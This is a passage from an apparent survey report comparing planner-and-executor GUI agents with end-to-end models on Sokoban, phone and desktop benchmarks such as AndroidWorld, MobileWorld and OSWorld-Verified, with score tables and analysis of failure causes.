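| Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.2% | 14.9% | 14.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.8% | 16.2% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.6% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.2% |

With Qwen3-VL-8B as executor, a planner four times as large raised the mismatch rate by 12 points and left the success rate at 2.2%. The likely cause is that the weaker model misreads more screens. Two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B agreed more often than this pair, but mostly on wrong answers. Their forms matched at about 16% of hand-overs, while each copy was right only about 3% of the time.

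Two copies of a strong model also disagree, partly because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. When Li and colleagues repeatedly asked Opus 5 about the same boards, two answers differed 26% to 29% of the time if both came from the same role, and 50% of the time if one came from the planner and the other from the executor. The different prompts and histories for the two roles therefore seem to change how the model reads the board.

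For the stronger models, most of the disagreement came from reading images. When a text description replaced the picture of the board, the mismatch rate between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 fell from 64.0% to 11.6%, and their success rate rose from 33.2% to 72.1%. An accessibility tree might help GUI agents in a similar way if the app provides a good one. Text did not help Qwen3-VL-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B, whose mismatch rate rose from 95.8% to 98.7%.

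### Giving the executor the facts

A controlled test gives better evidence that misreading the screen causes failures. Using 300 Sokoban positions, Li and colleagues gave the executor subtasks that were either feasible or blocked. In some trials, they added relevant facts that Opus 5 had read from the board. They checked only the executor's next reply, which was right if it handed control back to the planner on a blocked subtask or moved the player closer to the subtask's goal on a feasible one.

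| Executor | Blocked: handed back without facts | With facts | Feasible: useful first move without facts | With facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 94.5% | 69.9% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 91.0% | 39.2% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3.9% | 84.8% | 48.7% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.0% | 29.2% | 32.2% | 80.9% |

Forms filled in at random did not have this effect, so the content of the facts made the difference. With random forms, GPT-5.6 Sol handed back 0.1% of blocked subtasks, and Qwen3-VL-8B made a useful first move 29.2% of the time. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning in the games, so the models might do better without help in ordinary use.

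The facts more than doubled Qwen3-VL-8B's share of useful first moves, but the model still failed to hand back about 70% of the blocked subtasks. A small executor may therefore need separate training in when to stop, even if it reads the screen correctly. Until then, harness limits, such as stopping after several unchanged screens, are probably a safer way to catch failures than the executor's own reports.

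The facts also seemed to help over whole games. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra both received facts from Opus 5 throughout, their success rate rose from 47.2% to 80.1%. The size of this gain is doubtful, though. The paper describes these as Sokoban runs, but in its main comparison the same pair scored 75.1% on Sokoban without added facts.

### Repairing a disagreement

ConPAct can also try to settle a disagreement before the agent acts:

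1. The harness pauses all actions and lists the fields that differ, with both models' answers. It doesn't say which answer is right.
2. The executor looks at the screen again and replies. It can change its reading or its proposed action.
3. The planner does the same and can change its instruction.
4. The two models repeat this for up to three rounds, or until their forms match. The harness then uses the executor's last reply.

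For instance, if the models disagree about whether a dialog is open in a word processor, the planner might check the screen again, detect the dialog and instruct the executor to close it first.

The repair raised the Sokoban success rate for all four pairs of models. The table also shows how each model did when it played alone.

| Planner and executor | Executor alone | Planner alone | Pair | Pair with repair |
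|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 70.9% | 95.4% | 84.2% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | 66.2% | 83.8% | 75.1% | 86.6% |
| Kimi K3 and K2.6 | 45.7% | 68.9% | 57.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-9B | 6.2% | 22.6% | 12.0% | 15.7% |

Without the repair, every pair did worse than its planner alone, and only the GPT pair did better than its planner once the repair was added. In this game, the repair mostly recovered the performance the agent had lost by handing execution to a weaker model. It helped the pair with a 9-billion-parameter executor least. On MiniGrid, that pair scored 13.9% without the repair and 13.5% with it, while its planner alone scored 22.8%.

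Settling more disagreements also raised the success rate only slightly. On Sokoban, the GPT pair settled 98.0% of its disagreements with the full method and had a success rate of 86.6%. When only the executor could change its answers, the pair settled 37.7% and the success rate was 83.4%. Asking both models to check again without naming the disputed fields gave 83.2%. Most of the improvement over 75.1% may therefore come from checking again.

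Training helped the small executor more. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-32B as planner and Qwen3-VL-8B as executor on examples in which the two roles agreed or corrected a disagreement. The executor's Sokoban form was completely correct 92.1% of the time, compared with 44.1% after ordinary planner and executor training. The pair's success rate rose from 44.4% to 54.8%. The executor filled in the form before any discussion with the planner, so much of the benefit probably came from learning to read the board.

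On real desktop software, the repair made little difference. Li and colleagues ran 361 OSWorld tasks three times each. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 81.2% as a single agent, 80.9% when split into planner and executor, and 82.0% with the repair. Across four models, the repaired version beat the better of the other two setups by 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points, or about three or four tasks. The desktop form may miss many disagreements because its fields are coarse and allow "unknown". The results also list only one model per agent, so they don't test a small executor with a large planner.

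### Is planning or grounding to blame?

To find which half of an agent is weaker, many researchers read its failed runs and assign each one a cause. *ElderBench* (2026) does this for phone tasks designed around older adults, and *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) does it for agents that work through the screen or through text commands. Choi and colleagues had a language model label runs on OSWorld and WebForge, a web benchmark, and allowed several labels per run.

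| Source | Agent | Sample | Most common cause | Blamed on grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ElderBench* | AutoGLM | 63 failures | misunderstood request or unavailable function, 57.1% | 3.2%, including other action errors |
| *GUI vs. CLI* | GPT-5.4 | 80 failures | carrying out the workflow, 61.3% | no separate figure |
| Choi and colleagues, OSWorld | GPT-5.4-mini | 316 tasks | misunderstood goal, next step or result, 82.6% | 27.5% |
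| Choi and colleagues, WebForge | GPT-5.4-mini | 50 tasks | grounding, 70.0% | 70.0% |

What goes wrong depends heavily on the tasks. Some of the requests in *ElderBench* are indirect or vague, which makes misunderstandings more likely. Web pages often have many small targets close together, which Choi and colleagues give as the reason for the high share of grounding errors on WebForge. The studies also categorize failures differently. The remaining 38.7% of failures in *GUI vs. CLI* involve finding controls and navigating, which could mean choosing the wrong menu or missing the right one.

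A less common error can be more damaging than a common one. *Plover* (2026), which lets people correct an agent's plan while it works, examines 26 runs that went wrong. Seven involved misreading the screen and five involved grounding errors. In both groups, the agent had the right intention but picked the wrong element. People's corrections rescued 23 of the runs. In two of the other three, a planning error had sent the later steps in the wrong direction.

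Failures are also hard to attribute consistently. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) had two models label the same 4,529 failed phone runs from 13 agents, two of which paired a large planner with a separate 72-billion-parameter grounder. For almost every agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro attributed most failures to planning, while Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B attributed most to grounding and other execution problems.

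The researchers compared these labels with human ones for 559 runs. With six possible causes, Gemini matched the human label 45.1% of the time and Qwen 36.4%. Gemini's agreement rose to 75.3% when planning faults, grounding faults and combinations of the two were counted as a single cause. The models thus had particular trouble separating planning from grounding, a distinction needed to decide which half of the system to improve. The human labels aren't a firm standard either, since only one person labelled each run.

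Researchers can avoid such labels by giving an agent a correct plan and seeing whether it succeeds. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) did this early on in *VideoGUI*, with a GPT-4o agent in PowerPoint. The agent completed 20% of short subtasks with its own plans and 50% with step-by-step plans written by people. They concluded that planning was the bottleneck, but half the subtasks still failed with the right plan, so execution was clearly a problem too. On full tasks, which averaged almost 48 actions, the agent completed none with or without the human plans. GPT-4o was also poor at clicking by current standards. Even with a text-recognition tool, only 60.1% of its clicks landed within 100 pixels of the target.

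Tran and colleagues ran a related test with five newer agents. They gave the agents the user's request and a list of subtasks, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from the request without seeing the app. Success rose by 3.2 points in five categories of app and fell by 3.5 points in the other five. These lists were much less specific than the PowerPoint plans and could be wrong for a particular app, so planning could still be a major problem. In the five categories where the lists helped, they added 6.2 points on apps from AndroidWorld and only 2.3 on other apps, although the difference could be due to chance. Tran and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn what to do from a list of subtasks, but not where to find the controls in an unfamiliar app.

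## How do pairings compare with end-to-end agents on phone tasks?

On AndroidWorld, small executors paired with frontier planners score about as well as good end-to-end agents, and the published scores are too inconsistent to show which design is better. On MobileWorld, a harder benchmark, pairings had a clear lead at the end of 2025. Several end-to-end models outscored those pairings in 2026, but the pairings used older planners.

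### LAMO-3B with two planners

Wang and colleagues ran LAMO-3B on AndroidWorld with two planners, and on MiniWoB++ with and without a planner. The table also shows the main systems they compared it with. A dash means they gave no score.

| Agent | AndroidWorld | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|
| LAMO-3B alone | – | 50.0% |
| LAMO-3B in four roles | – | 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 31.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with LAMO-3B | 60.3% | 77.2% |
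| GPT-5 with LAMO-3B | 77.6% | – |
| GPT-5 with UI-Ins-7B | 74.1% | – |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 (one 32B model in several roles) | 73.3% | – |
| UI-Venus-72B (end-to-end) | 65.9% | – |

With LAMO-3B, Gemini completed 34 more AndroidWorld tasks than it did alone, but only about six more of the 92 MiniWoB++ tasks. MiniWoB++ pages are small and simple, so Gemini could probably hit most of the targets there without help.

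The Gemini baseline on AndroidWorld is uncertain, however. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 69.7%, which is higher than the model's score when paired with LAMO-3B. But 69.7% is also the published score of Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which Google trained to operate interfaces, so the two papers probably refer to different models. If so, training the large model for GUI work improved its score more than adding LAMO-3B did.

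The 77.6% is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues tested neither GPT-5 nor LAMO-3B alone on AndroidWorld. The executor adds a great deal if GPT-5 can complete 40% of the tasks by itself, but almost nothing if it can complete 75%. Chen and colleagues improved results by training GPT-5's executor, which shows that a poor executor can limit what a good planner achieves, but not how GPT-5 would do without an executor.

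The effect of the planner is clearer. With LAMO-3B as the executor, replacing Gemini with GPT-5 led to 20 more completed tasks. GPT-5 completed only four more tasks with LAMO-3B than with UI-Ins-7B, and the two pairings used different prompts. With 116 tasks, a score near 77% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so this difference is too small to show that the smaller executor is better.

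Wang and colleagues conclude that pairings have a higher ceiling than end-to-end agents because they can adopt each new planner. Their results support the claim that pairings can adopt new planners. The comparison with UI-Venus-72B is weaker evidence because it compares an open model with a frontier model of unknown size, and LAMO-3B with Gemini scored lower than UI-Venus. Step limits, which had a large effect in Zhang's tests, can also differ between rows.

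### A plan from a map of the app

A planner doesn't have to be a frontier model that looks at every screen. Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Stable Planner*, describe SPlanner, which writes the whole plan before the first action. It relies on an extended finite state machine for each app, which is a map of the app's screens, the operations that lead from one to another, and the settings that affect them. For example, to record a ten-second video:

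1. A person has already mapped the camera app. The map includes a "record a video" function, which is available only when video mode is on.
2. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, reads the user's request and picks the app and the functions it needs.
3. A search program finds a route through the map that performs those functions. Here the route switches to video mode, presses the button at the bottom of the screen, and presses it again after ten seconds.
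4. DeepSeek-V3 rewrites the route as a plan in plain language.
5. The executor, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, follows the plan one action at a time. It also receives the request, the current screenshot and its past actions.

The plan raised the executor's success rate on AndroidWorld from 35.0% to 63.8%, about 33 more tasks. This executor is not small, so the result is weak evidence of how a 3-billion-parameter model would use such a plan. It does show the value of app-specific knowledge, which the subtask lists in Tran and colleagues' test lacked.

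SPlanner produced correct plans for the vast majority of tasks, but more than a third of the tasks still failed. Mo and colleagues attribute the failures to an executor that skipped or added steps and misread complex images and long texts, and to some plans being too vague. For instance, a map made in advance can't specify which expenses in a list are duplicates.

Mapping an app takes one to two hours, and longer for complex apps. At that rate, the 20 apps in AndroidWorld would take 20 to 40 hours. Mapping may be reasonable for a company that automates a few of its own apps, but it would be impractical for an assistant meant to work with any app, especially as updates can make the maps wrong.

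### Re-runs of published scores

Scores on AndroidWorld often change when someone else runs the agent. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a study of how phone agents recover from failure, remeasures several agents on all 116 tasks.

| Agent | Published | One re-run | Another re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinalRun | 97.4% | – | 71.6% |
| Mobile-Agent-v3-32B | 73.3% | 68.1% | 65.5% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | – | 62.1% | 64.7% |
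| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 67.9% | 66.4% | 67.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 69.4% | 75.9% | 66.4% |

FinalRun scored even lower, at 59.9%, in a single trial run for *Coati* (2026), which presents another phone agent. Coati's own score ranged from 82.8% to 89.7% over three trials, a difference of eight tasks with no change to the agent, so a five-point gap between two papers means very little. *Coati* also notes that a newer general model can raise the score without any improvement in the agent around it, which is a reason not to rank agents that use different models.

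The re-runs also show the effect of splitting work among roles when the model stays the same. Mobile-Agent-v3-32B has several roles, and GUI-Owl-32B performs all of them. It completed seven more tasks than GUI-Owl-32B alone in one re-run and one more in the other. This is a small gain at best, and much less than LAMO-3B gained from a better planner.

AndroidWorld doesn't separate model sizes well either. The 32-billion-parameter version of GUI-Owl-1.5 beat the 2-billion-parameter version by 11 tasks in one re-run and lost to it by one task in the other.

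### Scores in late 2026

This table lists leading pairings and end-to-end agents, along with some smaller models. The MobileWorld scores cover the 117 tasks that an agent must complete through the screen alone. For some end-to-end models, the size in brackets is the number of parameters the model uses per token, which largely determines how much computation it needs.

| Agent | Date | Split? | Size of each part | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld |
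|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 + UI-Ins-7B | Oct 2025 | yes | undisclosed + 7B | 74.1% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro + UI-Ins-7B | Dec 2025 | yes | undisclosed + 7B | – | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 + LAMO-3B | Apr 2026 | yes | undisclosed + 3B | 77.6% | – |
| GPT-4o + BiGrounder-4B | Nov 2026 | yes | undisclosed + 4B | 72.4% | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol + GPT-6 Luna | 2026 | yes | both undisclosed | 81.0% | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol + Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | yes | undisclosed + 9B | 57.8% | – |
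| MAI-UI-8B | Dec 2025 | no | 8B | 70.7% | 27.5% |
| MAI-UI-235B | Dec 2025 | no | 235B (22B) | 76.7% | 39.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Feb 2026 | no | 32B | 69.4% | 43.9% |
| UI-Venus-1.5 | early 2026 | no | 30B (3B) | 77.6% | 17.1% |
| Xiaomi-GUI-0 | Jun 2026 | no | – | 78.9% | – |
| HyMobileAgent | Jul 2026 | no | similar to UI-Venus-1.5 | 82.6% | – |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | Jul 2026 | no | 27B | – | 82.1% |
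| UI-Venus-2-9B | by Oct 2026 | no | 9B | – | 65.8% |
| UI-Venus-2-27B | by Oct 2026 | no | 27B | – | 76.1% |
| Sico-GUI-9B | Dec 2026 | no | 9B | 61.5% | – |

The AndroidWorld scores for Zhang's two pairings use the benchmark's usual step limits. Under those limits, the best pairing is level with the best end-to-end models, such as those in *HyMobileAgent* (2026) and *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (Cao, 2026). With 100 actions per task, both of Zhang's pairings scored higher than any end-to-end model in the table. We can't tell how much of that lead comes from the design because we have no end-to-end scores under the same limit.

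Even GPT-4o, a planner from 2024, comes close to the GPT-5 pairings when its executor is BiGrounder-4B, the model from Shi and colleagues.

Sico-GUI, the newest entry, allows a rough comparison between training a small model and giving it a planner. It comes from Sico, an open-source Microsoft project for building AI "digital workers". The four Sico-GUI models start from Qwen3.5 and went through seven rounds of training, in which the model's own interactions supplied data for the next round. Local Model Watch's *Microsoft「Sico-GUI」シリーズ公開* (2026) gives these AndroidWorld scores from Microsoft's model card, averaged over three runs:

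| Size | Qwen3.5 | Sico-GUI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| 2B | 12.1% | 41.1% |
| 4B | 37.4% | 54.3% |
| 9B | 45.4% | 61.5% |

Zhang's smaller executor was the same Qwen3.5-9B. Under the usual limits, the planner therefore raised the base model's score by about 12 points and Microsoft's training raised it by about 16, although Zhang's executor only had to choose from a list of actions. The two approaches might work well together. According to its model card, Sico-GUI sometimes mistakes an unfinished task for a finished one, and a planner that checks the final screen could catch this.

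Sico-GUI doesn't lead its size class. MAI-UI-2B scored 49.1% and GUI-Owl-1.5-2B about 67%, both well above Sico-GUI-2B's 41.1%.

Agents that don't use the screen can match many of these scores. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 controlled the phone through text commands and completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld tasks and 51.9% of MobileWorld tasks. *HyMobileAgent* lists the same model at 56.0% on AndroidWorld. If text commands can access an app's data, a visual executor may be unnecessary.

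### Harder phone tasks

MobileWorld has 201 tasks in 20 apps. *Trace2World* (2026) reports that 73 of the 117 tasks that use only the screen involve more than one app. Agents with similar scores on AndroidWorld can score very differently on MobileWorld. Among end-to-end agents, UI-Venus-72B fell from 65.9% on AndroidWorld to 16.4% on MobileWorld, and MAI-UI-235B fell from 76.7% to 39.7%. The pairing of GPT-5 with UI-Ins-7B fell less, from 74.1% to 54.0%.

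One explanation is that longer tasks need more planning, which a frontier model does better. Another is that developers had spent more than a year improving their models on AndroidWorld, while a general planner like GPT-5 depended less on familiarity with the benchmark's apps. Apple's small iPhone planner was similarly weak on apps unlike those it had trained on. Under either explanation, a pairing should do better when the tasks are unfamiliar.

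The choice of planner mattered most when the agent had to ask the user for missing information, as in 45 of the MobileWorld tasks. Zhou and colleagues report these results, all with UI-Ins-7B as executor:

| Planner | Screen only | Must ask the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.8% | 37.8% |

MAI-UI-235B, whose training included asking questions, scored 51.1% on the second group. It beat two of the three pairings there but lost to all three on the screen-only tasks. So an end-to-end agent can make up for weaker general reasoning when its developers have trained it in the skill a task needs.

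End-to-end agents then improved quickly. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter successor to MAI-UI from the same team. It completed 82.1% of the screen-only tasks, compared with 36.2% for the 32-billion-parameter MAI-UI seven months earlier. The team trained it with RL on runs of more than 100 steps, in up to about 10,000 simulated environments at once, and used over 100 physical phones. The training programme replaced tasks with harder ones once the model had mastered them.

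The same team created MobileWorld, which may have helped it choose suitable training tasks. But UI-Venus-2, from another developer, scored 76.1% with 27 billion parameters and 65.8% with 9 billion. Even the smaller version scored ten points higher than the best 2025 pairing.

General models also improved enough to work without a separate executor. In *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, Gemini 3.1 Pro working alone completed 58.1% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 70.1% and Kimi K3 74.4%. The comparison includes no pairings, so it doesn't show whether a small executor would raise these scores. The fairest test would be to run GPT-5.6 Sol alone and with a 2026 grounder, using the same prompts and step limit.

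The ranking was similar on real phones. Qwen-UI-Agent completed 92.2% of 409 tasks in 104 apps used in China, while frontier models working alone completed 85% to 89% and GUI-Owl-1.5-32B completed 32.4%. Because a checker can't read the internal state of real apps, five AI judges voted on each run. Their verdicts matched those of experts on 92.8% of a sample of 666 runs.

The division between planner and executor returns when a job spans several devices. Qwen-UI-Agent's harness has a planner that divides such jobs into subtasks and calls Qwen-UI-Agent for those that need a screen. The harness can run several copies of the agent at once, each using a different app on its own virtual display. In one demonstration, the agent finds receipts among a phone's photos, moves them to a computer and lists them in a spreadsheet. The Qwen-UI-Agent report gives examples of this arrangement but no success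 rate.

### Why phones suit small executors

Phone tasks require few types of action. MAI-UI lists only eleven, including asking the user a question and ending the task. Four can take a screen position: click, long press, swipe and drag. There are no right-clicks, hovers or keyboard shortcuts.

Phone targets are also easier to find, because a button must be large enough for a fingertip and one app usually fills the screen. If the planner writes "tap the plus button", the executor has fewer plus buttons to choose from than on a desktop with several windows open. Zhou and colleagues found that reducing phone screenshots from 1080p to 720p hardly affected MAI-UI's performance and made each training step about 50% faster, although 540p was too coarse.

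The grounding results show that a small model loses little on phones. The test's basic instructions describe how the target looks, and its advanced instructions describe what the user wants to achieve.

| Platform | Instruction | MAI-UI-2B | MAI-UI-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | basic | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| Android | advanced | 84.2% | 93.2% |
| Windows | basic | 84.9% | 93.0% |
| Windows | advanced | 64.0% | 78.7% |
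| Linux | basic | 75.4% | 86.9% |
| Linux | advanced | 60.2% | 77.6% |

With basic instructions on Android, the 2-billion-parameter model is less than two points behind a model sixteen times larger. On Linux, the gap is more than 11 points. A planner can take advantage of the small gap on Android by describing how a button looks rather than why the user wants it.

A small model with good grounding can still fail most tasks when it works alone. MAI-UI-2B completed only 11.1% of the screen-only MobileWorld tasks, and further RL by Tang and colleagues raised this to 17.1%. If the model hit 96.3% of its targets and never recovered from a miss, it would still get through a 30-click task about a third of the time. Missed clicks are therefore unlikely to explain most of its failures, and choosing the right steps is probably the larger problem.

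## How do pairings compare with end-to-end agents on desktop tasks?

Pairings of a frontier planner with a small grounder led OSWorld-Verified in the summer of 2025. Single models matched them that autumn and scored well above them in 2026, some with only 27 to 35 billion parameters. The best score of late 2026 comes from a frontier model that clicks, types and writes scripts in one loop. The public leaderboards don't identify any small grounder working with a planner of that generation, so it is unclear whether a small grounder would still help.

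### The pairings of 2025

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced the corrected benchmark in July 2025, after about 300 reports of faults in the original. Unless the text names another source, the scores below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. They can differ from the scores in the agents' own papers, some of which used the uncorrected tasks.

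Agent S2, from the company Simular, divides planning and grounding among several components. One large model splits the task into subtasks and revises the list after each subtask, and another chooses the individual actions. Each action that needs a position goes to one of three specialist grounders. A vision-language model finds buttons and icons from a description. A text-recognition tool finds exact words, so the agent can select a passage from one phrase to another. The third grounder handles spreadsheets and locates cells by row and column instead of screen position. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner, Agent S2 completed 45.8% of tasks within 50 steps.

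Jedi is a simpler pairing, with a single 7-billion-parameter grounder. Its planner was o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI that the leaderboard also lists on its own:

| Step limit | o3 alone | o3 with Jedi-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9.1% | 42.4% |
| 50 | 17.2% | 50.6% |
| 100 | 23.0% | 51.0% |

At 100 steps, the pairing completed about 100 more tasks than its planner, o3, did alone. This is the best evidence from OSWorld that a small executor can make up for a large model's weakness at operating a screen, although the two agents also had different prompts. Other planners may gain less from a small executor, because o3 seems to have been unusually bad at operating a screen for its general ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, completed 35.6% of tasks alone.

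In GTA1, the planner proposes several possible next steps before each action, a judge model picks one, and a grounder trained with RL finds the target. To change a cell's format, for example, the planner might propose opening the Format menu, right-clicking the cell or pressing a keyboard shortcut. Comparing these proposals requires only computation, whereas a wrong click may change the document.

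With o3 as planner, GTA1 scored 53.1% at 100 steps and 48.6% at 50, while Jedi scored two points lower at 100 steps and two points higher at 50. The standard error of a score near 50% is about 2.6 points on this benchmark, so these results don't show that the judge helped. With GPT-5 as planner, GTA1 scored 63.4%. The change of planner probably accounts for most of that gain, but the grounder may also have differed, because GTA1 grounders come in more than one size and the leaderboard doesn't list which one each run used.

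CoAct-1's planner (o3) hands each subtask either to a programmer model, which writes and runs a script, or to a GUI operator, which works through the screen. The operator is OpenAI's computer-use-preview, itself an end-to-end agent, so CoAct-1 separates planning from execution but doesn't use a small executor. At 100 steps, the operator alone scored 30.5% and the full system scored 59.9%. At 150 steps, the full system scored 60.76%.

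Simular then dropped the upper planning layer. In Agent S3, one large model chooses each action or passes a job to a coding agent, and a small grounder, typically UI-TARS-1.5-7B, finds where to click. With GPT-5 as planner, Agent S3 averaged 62.6% over ten runs. A second version attempts each task ten times on separate virtual machines. A model describes what changed in each attempt, and a judge uses these descriptions to choose one. This raised the score to 69.9%.

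Ten attempts are easy to arrange in a benchmark, where every machine is a disposable copy, but much harder for a real user. If the task is to send an invoice, the agent would need a copy of the email account as well as the computer, or the customer might receive ten invoices.

| Agent | Listed | Planner | Executor | Step limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 | Jul 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | three specialist grounders | 50 | 45.8% |
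| Jedi | Jul 2025 | o3 | Jedi-7B | 100 | 51.0% |
| GTA1 | Jul 2025 | o3 | GTA1 grounder | 100 | 53.1% |
| CoAct-1 | Aug 2025 | o3 | computer-use-preview, or scripts | 150 | 60.8% |
| GTA1 | Oct 2025 | GPT-5 | GTA1 grounder | 100 | 63.4% |
| Agent S3 | Oct 2025 | GPT-5 | small grounder, or scripts | 100 | 62.6% |
| Agent S3, best of ten | Oct 2025 | GPT-5 | small grounder, or scripts | 100 | 69.9% |
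| Agent S3 | Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | small grounder, or scripts | 100 | 66.0% |
| Agent S3, best of ten | Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | small grounder, or scripts | 100 | 72.6% |

### How the end-to-end models caught up

In July 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best end-to-end score, 43.9%, about nine points below GTA1. Two projects then showed that specialised training could improve end-to-end agents. OpenCUA, from the University of Hong Kong and Moonshot AI, published its demonstrations and models for others to build on. UI-TARS-2, from ByteDance, relied on reinforcement learning over runs of many steps.

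| Model | Parameters | Listed | Step limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-7B | 7B | Jul 2025 | 100 | 26.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 32B | Jul 2025 | 100 | 34.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 72B | Oct 2025 | 100 | 45.0% |
| UI-TARS-2 | – | Oct 2025 | 100 | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | undisclosed | Oct 2025 | 100 | 62.9% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 8B | Jan 2026 | 50 | 46.1% |
| EvoCUA | – | Jan 2026 | 50 | 56.7% |
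| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 32B | Mar 2026 | 50 | 55.4% |
| Holo3 | 35B (3B per token) | Apr 2026 | 100 | 80.4% |
| Navigator n2 | 27B | Aug 2026 | – | 85.3% |

UI-TARS-2 only matched GTA1 with o3, a pairing from three months earlier, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the GPT-5 pairings from the same month, ending the pairings' clear lead. In April 2026, H Company's Holo3 scored almost eight points higher than Agent S3's best result, without the ten attempts Agent S3 had used.

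Small models improved as well. Meituan's EvoCUA-8B completed slightly more tasks than OpenCUA-72B, which is nine times its size. With the same limit of 50 steps, it scored within five points of o3 paired with Jedi-7B. A small model working alone could therefore do nearly as well as one with a large planner had done six months earlier. H Company has since released *Holo3.1* in sizes down to 0.8 billion parameters.

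The step limits in these tables matter more for strong agents than for weak ones, because extra steps don't help much if an agent can't recover from its mistakes. Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. OpenCUA-7B scored 24.3%, 28.2% and 26.6% at the same limits.

Navigator n2 comes from Yutori, a company that develops computer-use agents. Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) describes a training loop in which agents help to make their own training tasks:

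1. An agent explores an application to find out what it can do, and a new task comes from what it finds.
2. The team writes a checker that inspects the final state of the machine, such as whether a calendar invitation exists.
3. Agents attempt the task many times, which exposes correct runs that the checker rejects and wrong runs that it accepts.
4. The model trains on the corrected tasks with SFT and RL. Once it can reliably solve a task, that task moves from RL to SFT, and harder ones replace it.
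5. The new model's failures suggest the next round of tasks.

Yutori made more than 10,000 tasks in two months this way. A pairing's developers could train a planner on the same tasks, so the method doesn't by itself favor a single model. But one round of training can improve both the decisions and the clicks of a single model.

### OSWorld-Verified in late 2026

The table gives the best score for one agent built around a frontier model, followed by scores for leading models and agents.

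| Agent or model | Score |
|---|---|
| openJiuwen with Claude Opus 5 | 93.5% |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| Navigator n2 | 85.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.0% |

The Qwen score comes from Steel.dev, which tracks results that developers report. The Kimi, GPT and Gemini scores come from Yutori's comparison table. The scores are so close that the benchmark no longer separates the models well. Every agent here scores above the 72.4% that people achieved on the original OSWorld tasks.

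The top result comes from the openJiuwen Team (2026), in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*. The team, at Huawei, did not train a model or add an executor. Claude Opus 5 chooses every action, and the harness does the checking:

- **Before the task:** a read-only pass looks at the files, settings and applications that the task mentions, and collects relevant rules about the software.
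- **During the task:** the harness keeps the last three screenshots, counts unsaved edits and remaining actions, and refuses a call that has already failed six times in the same way.
- **After each action:** the harness reports whether it delivered the click or keystroke to the right window and returns a new picture of that window.

Anthropic's own agent scored 83.4% with the same model, so the harness appears to add ten points, about as much as GTA1 gained when GPT-5 replaced o3. But part of the ten points may come from scripts. The openJiuwen agent can run shell commands and edit files, which don't count towards its limit of 100 actions, while the leaderboard records no coding actions for Anthropic's entry. Consistent with this, the openJiuwen agent gained 20.8 points on operating-system tasks but only 0.1 on Chrome tasks.

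The team also removed parts of the harness one at a time. Without state tracking, and with only the latest screenshot, the score on 93 multi-application tasks fell by 6.6 points. Keeping every screenshot instead of only the latest barely helped. With most of the checks after each action removed, the system completed two fewer of 49 tasks, but neither failure came from a missing check, so the difference may be due to chance. Each test was run only once.

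High scores on this benchmark also need some discounting, given D'Oro and colleagues' success with a script that replays recorded actions.

### Two scores on OSWorld 2.0

Yutori reports that Navigator n2 scores 65.2% on OSWorld 2.0, the harder successor to OSWorld. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026) gave the best result as 20.6%. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

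The 20.6% is Claude Opus 4.8's rate of fully completed tasks, and its partial score in the same run was 54.8%. Yutori's 65.2% for n2 is also a partial score, so n2 leads Opus 4.8 by about ten points, not 45. The distinction matters because an expense claim with the right receipts but the wrong amount could pass 26 of 27 checkpoints and still be useless to the claimant.

Steel.dev collects both scores where developers have published them:

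| Agent or model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular's own run |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | offline subset |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 70.5% | offline subset |
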